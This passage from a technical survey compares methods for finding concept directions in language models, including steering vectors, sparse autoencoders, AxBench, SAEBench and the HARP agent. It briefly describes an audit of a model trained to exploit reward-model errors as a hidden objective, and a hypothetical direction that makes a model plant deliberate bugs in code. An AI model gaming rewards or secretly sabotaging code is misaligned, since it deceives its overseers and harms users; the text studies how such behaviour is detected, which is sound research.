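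To turn each set of adapters into vectors, the experimenter ran the same prompts with and without the adapters and took the difference between the average activations. This is a difference in means between two versions of the model instead of two kinds of text. In five of the 20 runs, descriptions of what the vectors did closely matched descriptions of what the adapters did. Three of the five gave clean control over a single behaviour, which was asking follow-up questions in one, preaching in another, and showing empathy in the third. Another added a third character to conversations when pushed one way and produced alliterative, poetic text when pushed the other way, effects that are not opposites in any ordinary sense.

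The match between descriptions is a rough measure. Scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86 across all 20 runs. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere and scored 0.80, although the corresponding vectors did not make it rude. A behaviour that adapters can produce therefore may not correspond to a direction, even when the score is fairly high.

A perturbation can also have a large effect that differs from one input to the next. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) look for directions with consistent effects instead of large ones, in networks that control robot arms. They learn a set of directions together and compute how adding each one changes the network's prediction in each scene. The loss rewards a high cosine between the changes that one direction causes in different scenes, and a low cosine between the changes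 that different directions cause. It would penalise a direction that moved the arm left in one scene and right in another.

Training uses recorded demonstrations but no movement labels. Gökmen and colleagues measure how far each direction moves the gripper, the robot's hand, only after training. If a direction moves it 2 centimetres to the left and the target is 6 centimetres to the left, they can add three times the direction, up to a set limit. A person or another model has to supply the target. On a difficult set of simulated tasks, steering raised one network's success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, and on a real arm the score rose from 32% to 79%.

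Movements are easier to identify than changes in text because a researcher can measure them in centimetres, but the choice of measurement still matters. A direction that changed only how firmly the gripper closed would hardly affect its position, so a search for directions that move the gripper would miss it.

### Putting a question before the input

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, disturb the prompt instead of the activations. They put the same text Q, such as "Is it found in the desert? Object:", before each of 80 object names p, and compute

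m(Q + p) − m(p),

where m is the activation at the last token in the final layer and Q + p is the combined text.

They derive two directions from these shifts. The first is the average shift over all objects. For the second, they have the model answer the question for each object, then subtract the average shift for objects where it answered "no" from the average shift for those where it answered "yes". Suppose the shift is (5, 1) for "camel", where the model answers "yes", and (5, −1) for "piano", where it answers "no". The average is (5, 0), which reflects only that the prompt contained the question, while the difference is (0, 2), which reflects the answer.

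This arithmetic fits the steering results. LeVi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether 12 unrelated objects, such as a piano and a calendar, belonged to a given concept. For all three concepts tested, adding the yes-minus-no direction changed the answer from "no" to "yes" for 11 or 12 of the objects. Adding the average shift changed at most two. The added vector had to be as long as the activation in Llama and 0.3 times that length in Gemma.

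A direction that represented only "yes" would pass the same test, so trying the desert direction on an unrelated yes–no question would help. The directions had much less effect on open-ended answers. They also did not make the models call neutral prompts malicious when LeVi and colleagues used a prefix containing a question about attacks.

A single direction leaves out much of a prefix's effect. LeVi and colleagues added the average shift to activations without the prefix, then measured how far the results still were from the activations with the prefix. In the best case, 59% of the original distance remained. In Llama, 97% remained for the question about attacks.

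When the model's answers are used as labels, the direction reflects the model's judgement, including its mistakes. LeVi and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's verdicts on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, and examined the cases where the verdicts differed from the datasets' labels. The classifiers agreed with the model in 69% of these cases for Llama and 74% for Gemma. The method is unsupervised in that nobody labels the inputs, but the researcher has to name the concept in the prefix.

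### Weighting texts by the model's word probabilities

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, also replace human labels with the model's output, but they use its probabilities instead of yes–no answers. They show the model a sentence, ask which gender it describes, and compute

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word. Sentences with s above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral. If h₀ is the average neutral activation, the vector for the female group is

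v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s,

where the sums run over that group. The final direction is v_F minus the corresponding male vector, after scaling both to length 1.

Sentences count more in the weighted average when the model strongly favours one gender on them. Suppose two sentences in the female group have activations of (4, 0) and (1, 3) relative to neutral, and s values of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. The weighted average is (3.7, 0.3), while an ordinary average would be (2.5, 1.5).

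In six of eight models, s correlated more strongly with projections on the weighted direction than with projections on the ordinary difference in means. In the other two, the correlations were equal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.98 for the weighted direction and 0.84 for the difference in means. The method uses s as its weights, which partly explains this advantage. But in six models, removing the component along the weighted direction also reduced gender bias more than removing the component along the difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical size of s fell from 0.65 to 0.32 with the first and to 0.60 with the second.

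The direction transferred imperfectly to a pronoun-choice task. In Qwen-1.8B, projections still correlated with bias at 0.82, but most were too far towards the female side. Cyberey and colleagues had to subtract a new average, computed from a third of the new examples, before the correction worked well.

This method doesn't require anyone to label sentences, but gender enters it in three places: the lists of female and male words, the question put to the model, and the sentences, which ChatGPT wrote using gender-coded vocabulary. Cyberey and colleagues later extended the method to racial bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same approach for race, with sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English. A direction derived from those sentences could represent dialect as well as race.

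### How the choice of prompts limits the result

The table shows what a researcher has to supply for each method.

| Method | Prompts or inputs | Behaviour chosen beforehand | Concept named beforehand | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | One prompt at a time | None, but the naming step asks for style | No | None |
| Causal differentiating concepts | Inputs on which the behaviour varies | Yes, such as refusal | No | Groups based on the model's output |
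| Vectors or adapters with large effects | Prompts on which to measure the effect | None | No | None |
| Consistent robot directions | Recorded demonstrations | None for training, gripper movement for use | No | None |
| Context prefixes | Inputs and a prefix | The answer to the prefix's question | Yes | The model's yes–no answers |
| Probability weighting | Texts that evoke the concept | The choice between two lists of words | Yes | The model's word probabilities |

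Four of the six methods need no concept name, but all of them need inputs, which limit what they can find. Mallavarapu and Gu used 20 prompts for descriptions, dialogue, personal reflections and workplace messages. Few of these have a right or wrong answer, so the prompts were unlikely to reveal a direction for truth. The labelling model also had to describe style in one word without naming the subject, so even a component that represented subject matter would have received a stylistic label.

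The adapter experiment on Qwen used prompts such as "Drunk Friends at 3 AM" to draw the model away from its usual assistant style. Empathy, preachiness and follow-up questions would probably vary in such conversations. Prompts about programming might have led to quite different adapters.

PCA on sampled answers can't find a direction along which the answers don't vary. A search for perturbations can add a vector that no text would produce, but it still measures the vector's effect only on the chosen prompts. Suppose h₁ is 1 for programming requests and 0 for everything else, h₂ controls whether the model puts a deliberate bug in its code, and the later layers compute h₁h₂. Changing h₂ has no effect when the request is for a poem, so a search that used only poem requests would never find h₂.

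Using a wide range of prompts helps only partly. Suppose 1% of the prompts are programming requests, and a push along h₂ changes the later activations by 5 on those and by 0 on the others. Its average squared change is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. A push that makes every answer slightly more formal, changing the activations by 1 each time, has an average squared change of 1 and so ranks higher. To find the direction for deliberate bugs first, the researcher would have to use mostly programming prompts, which requires some idea of where the unusual behaviour might occur.

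## How discovered directions compare with those built from contrast sets

The largest tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) measure how well they find concepts that researchers have already named. Researchers can build contrast sets for such concepts. For example, someone looking for deliberate bugs in code can write examples with and without them. A method that does poorly on this task can still be useful for finding out what else a model might be doing, when the researcher doesn't yet have a concept to build a contrast set around.

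### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were descriptions that a language model had written for latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. In the positive half, GPT-4o-mini worked the concept into its answers to instructions. In the negative half, the Gemma model answered other instructions normally. The test set also had some hard negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

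To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model answer ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength using half the instructions and reported the score on the other half. The score was the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, as in the steering tests of Feature Stories.

The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
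|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means beat the SAE on both tasks. The detection ranking changed little when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which left the concept in only about 1% of the examples. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than adding either direction. ReFT-r1 came closer to prompting. It trains a vector to detect the concept and also to make the model more likely to produce the positive examples. A single direction can therefore steer better than the other methods'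 low scores suggest.

### Naming the latent and finding it

The two SAE rows use the same dictionary. In one, Wu and colleagues used the latent whose description matched the concept. In the other, they ignored the descriptions and used the latent that best separated the training examples, which raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the SAE's poor detection performance therefore came from choosing latents by their descriptions, because the dictionary usually contained a different latent that detected the concept fairly well.

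Descriptions often score well in tests of their own, but those tests check whether a description fits texts that activate the latent. AxBench instead starts from texts that fit the description and checks whether the latent is active. In the earlier example, a latent responds only to German scientists but has the description "scientists", which scores 0.99 on the first kind of test. If 10% of the scientists in the AxBench texts were German, the latent would be active on 10% of the positives and none of the negatives. Its AUROC would then be 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, since ties count as half.

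The 0.917 may also overstate what the dictionary contains, because word counts did almost as well. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote most of the negatives, so a latent that responded to GPT-4o-mini's style could be selected. For a programming concept, a latent for code could also be selected, because all the positives were code and most of the negatives were ordinary text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which helps expose a latent for its style, but there were few of them. The latents chosen with labels also steered no better than the original ones. This could be because some of them represented a confound, but the linear probe's scores show that a good detector can steer badly anyway.

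Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were a weakness. They tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen responded in May 2026 that better labels make SAEs much better at steering. They matched latents with the tags on Stack Exchange posts. If a latent flags a share h of the posts with a tag and a share f of the others, their score for the match is

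2h / (1 + h + 999f),

which is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate when one post in a thousand has the tag. A latent that flags 60% of baseball posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.46. One that flags 90% and 1% scores only 0.15, because nearly all its flags would be wrong if baseball were that rare.

For each of 11 forums, they removed latents with little apparent influence on the output, then kept at most the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steered Gemma-2-9B by setting the latent to a fixed level of activity. On several forums, the scores were close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reported on this model for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training low-rank adapters. The scores remained below those for prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as in AxBench.

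Part of the improvement came from easier concepts, since "baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than many of the original descriptions, and prompting improved too. But selecting the latents also helped, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the tags that some latent matched well, whereas AxBench tested every method on its whole list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that some SAE latents are good steering directions. But they used labels to find those latents, and they could have used the same tagged posts to compute a difference in means for each tag. Without a comparison between the two methods, it is unclear what the SAE adds once the labels exist.

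### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on harmful intent in users' prompts, a concept that matters for safety. They expected a probe using only a few latents to transfer well because it would be less likely to learn confounds.

The training set contained harmful requests from HarmBench, some with added jailbreaks, and harmless requests from Alpaca. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

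A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent didn't fit even the training data well. Probes that combined about 20 latents did, but they performed distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

Some of the useful information was missing from the latents. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data. They offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions needed to represent it. Latents for confounds may also be as easy for a sparse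 probe to use as latents for the real signal.

The linear probe's success depended on the contrast set. Wang, Wei and colleagues had found that classifiers for harmful prompts could miss nearly every harmful prompt in a new dataset. Smith and colleagues' hard examples and their SAE probably both helped to prevent this. Among the SAE latents that best separated an early version of the two datasets, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes.

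The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and made research on them a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploration.

### Whether a better autoencoder would change the result

A newer SAE might do better than those in AxBench, but researchers would need a reliable way to recognise it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, named for their nested dictionaries of several sizes, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures.

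*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious faults in two of those five. Both test how removing some latents affects linear probes. In spurious correlation removal, a probe for profession has also learned gender, and removing the gender latents should make it better at predicting profession. In targeted probe perturbation, removing the latents for one profession should damage the probe for that profession and leave the others alone.

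When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data with known directions, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even when the test removed the usual ten latents.

Chanin also ran the same tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If a test's scores have standard deviation s, the single-run scores of two SAEs must differ by about 3.93s for the comparison to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is 0.086 for spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, and 0.008 for the best measure, which tests small groups of latents on 113 classification tasks. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished four similar Matryoshka SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

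These faults don't affect AxBench, which uses different tests, but they make it harder to tell whether a new design would close the gap. The most reliable measure also concerns concepts that somebody named beforehand, and none of SAEBench's eight measures tests whether an SAE can help researchers find something they did not know to look for.

### Concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher specifies the concept in advance and can use many other methods. An SAE is also at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. In discovery, the researcher is looking for concepts and needs a list of candidates to choose from, which a difference in means can't supply.

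Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may understand surprise but not know that surprising headlines attract more readers.

Their first example is a method they had developed for explaining labelled texts. They train an SAE on text embeddings, select latents that predict an outcome such as the number of clicks on a headline, and have a language model describe these latents as hypotheses. For headlines, the candidate hypotheses included protests and questions about how to do something. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model, and people rated them more helpful.

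In the second example, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related kind of dictionary. A model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". At the end of the first line, a latent for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and experiments that altered the activations supported that explanation.

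An imperfect latent is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, it is a poor detector, but it may still give the researcher the idea of testing protests. The researcher can then label the headlines directly, without the latent.

The argument explains how an SAE could fail in AxBench and still be useful, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best method of discovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at identifying confounds and badly labelled data. One such method, according to Smith and colleagues, is to read the texts to which an ordinary linear probe gives the highest scores.

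### HARP

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether concept directions can be discovered without a trained dictionary. Their method, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), uses a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with its surrounding text. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives an activation without its text and searches the database for similar ones. It looks for a theme in the retrieved texts, averages the activations that fit it to get a direction, and removes that direction from the original activation. It then searches again with what remains.

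Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the nearest texts are about music, and their average points along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 3). If the next search returns texts about legal disputes and none about music, the agent accepts music as a concept and continues with legal disputes.

In the main test, each method listed five concepts based on the average activation over a passage, which was either a summary of a bill in the US Congress or a short Wikipedia text. A judge model rated how important each concept was to the passage and how well the five together covered its content. HARP scored higher on both measures than an SAE and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It did so for both kinds of passage, whether the judge compared the concepts with the passage itself or with human annotations. Balasubramanian and Feizi report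 that HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the trained methods.

The way concepts were named probably accounts for part of the SAE's low score. Its answers came from existing descriptions of its latents, while HARP could write a new description for each passage. The judge's instructions limited vague concepts such as "legal language" to 1 point out of 5 for importance.

HARP also depended on what was in the database. The first version had few legal texts and no activations close to the subjects of the bills. Adding some legal documents fixed this, which is much easier than retraining an SAE, but the researchers first had to notice that legal texts were missing.

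A second test used 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The methods received an activation from a request for a hint, but not the model's reply. When closely related guesses were counted as correct, the activation oracle was right 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. HARP needed only one database search for each guess.

### The search for a hidden objective

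Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to what safety researchers want from discovery. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three uncovered the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data, so the result shows that such an audit can work but doesn't measure how much the SAE contributed. Smith and colleagues list auditing among a few "signs of life" for SAEs.

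### A test for claims of discovery

A claim that a method has discovered a concept in a model is convincing if it meets four conditions:

1. **Nobody named the concept beforehand.** Otherwise, the method has only located something the researcher was already looking for.
2. **The label predicts new examples.** A description may fit the texts that suggested it and fail on others.
3. **Changing the direction changes the model's output in the expected way.** Otherwise, the model may not use the information.
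4. **The method reveals something that reading the texts alone would not.** The fair comparison is a person or language model with the same texts and no activations.

The table applies these conditions to the results above.

| Result | Concept not named | Label predicts new examples | Causal effect | More than reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench latents with matching descriptions | No | Weakly | Weak | Not tested |
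| Latents matched with Stack Exchange tags | No | Tested mainly by steering | Yes | Not tested |
| Question-mark latent | Yes | Yes, on inspection | Not tested | Doubtful |
| Concepts that predict clicks | Yes | Mostly | Not tested | Yes |
| "Rabbit" before the second line | Yes | Based on example texts | Yes | Yes |
| HARP on passages | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| HARP on secret words | Only the type of answer | Right in 73% of cases | Not tested | Not tested |

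The "rabbit" result is the strongest because readers can't tell from the finished poem when the model selected the word. The question-mark latent revealed something the researchers had missed, but a classifier using word and punctuation frequencies would probably have revealed it too. The concepts that predict clicks are discoveries about headlines and readers, so the third condition would require an experiment on readers instead of an intervention on a model.

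HARP's passages don't meet the fourth condition because each one contains the answer. A language model could read a bill and list its main concepts without any activations. The test measures how much of a text's content a method can recover from an average activation, which is useful to know but isn't discovery. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested HARP's directions for detection and steering on ten AxBench concepts. HARP outperformed the SAE, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.704 and a steering score of 0.20 against 0.02. But in this test the agent had each concept's name and wrote 25 contrast pairs for it, so these results are for directions built from contrast sets.

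The secret words come closer to meeting the fourth condition, because a request for a hint doesn't contain the word. But the methods weren't given the model's hints, and a person who read several of them might well guess "moon". A fair test would compare HARP with a reader who had the hints.

The hidden-objective audit clearly meets the first condition, and the organisers knew the right answer, so they could check the teams' conclusions. It is unclear whether the SAE itself meets the other conditions, because the teams could combine it with the training data and the model's behaviour. Among the methods based on a model's own behaviour, the style directions from sampled answers meet the first and third conditions. The comparison with text embeddings partly checks the fourth.

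### Turning a candidate into a contrast set

Once a discovered concept has a description, a researcher can test it like any named concept. The first step is to write new texts with and without the concept, rather than reuse the texts that suggested the description. The same person or model should write both sets, to avoid the confound in AxBench. The positives should include kinds of examples that were missing from the latent's top texts, and the negatives should include near misses. HARP's agent can do part of this by writing texts that resemble the retrieved ones but lack the suspected concept.

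The researcher then checks whether the latent separates the new texts, computes a difference in means from them, and compares that direction with the latent's. These steps can reveal and repair a fault that Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for any mammal and a further (0, 1) for a pig, so a text about a pig has the activation (1, 1). The sparsity penalty favours a single latent for concepts that occur together, so the SAE may learn one latent for (1, 1) and a "mammal" latent that stays off for pigs. The "mammal" latent's top texts would be about cats and horses, so "mammals" would seem a perfect description of it.

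A researcher who got the idea of a mammal direction from the SAE could find a better one with a contrast set of 10 texts about pigs, 90 about other mammals and 100 about birds. The latent would miss the pigs in this set. If the texts about birds have the activation (0, 0), the difference in means is (1, 0.1). Before scaling to length 1, this direction gives the pigs a score of 1.1, the other mammals 1 and the birds 0, so it detects all the mammals.

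The contrast set can also show that the latent's description was wrong. If the latent fails on the new texts but the difference in means detects and steers the concept, the model represents the described concept and the latent represents something else, perhaps something narrower. If neither does better than word counts, the researcher has little reason to believe the description. Comparing the directions themselves also requires allowing for sampling error.

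To build the contrast set, the researcher must again choose an opposite, because the latent doesn't define one. For a latent that is active when a model admits a mistake, the negatives could be texts in which the model hides a mistake or texts in which it makes none. The researcher can compute a direction from each and see which is closer to the latent's direction and has the more similar effect on the output. A discovered concept may also turn out to be a confound in an existing contrast set, as with the question marks in Alpaca. The researcher then needs to balance it across the two sides and recompute the original direction.
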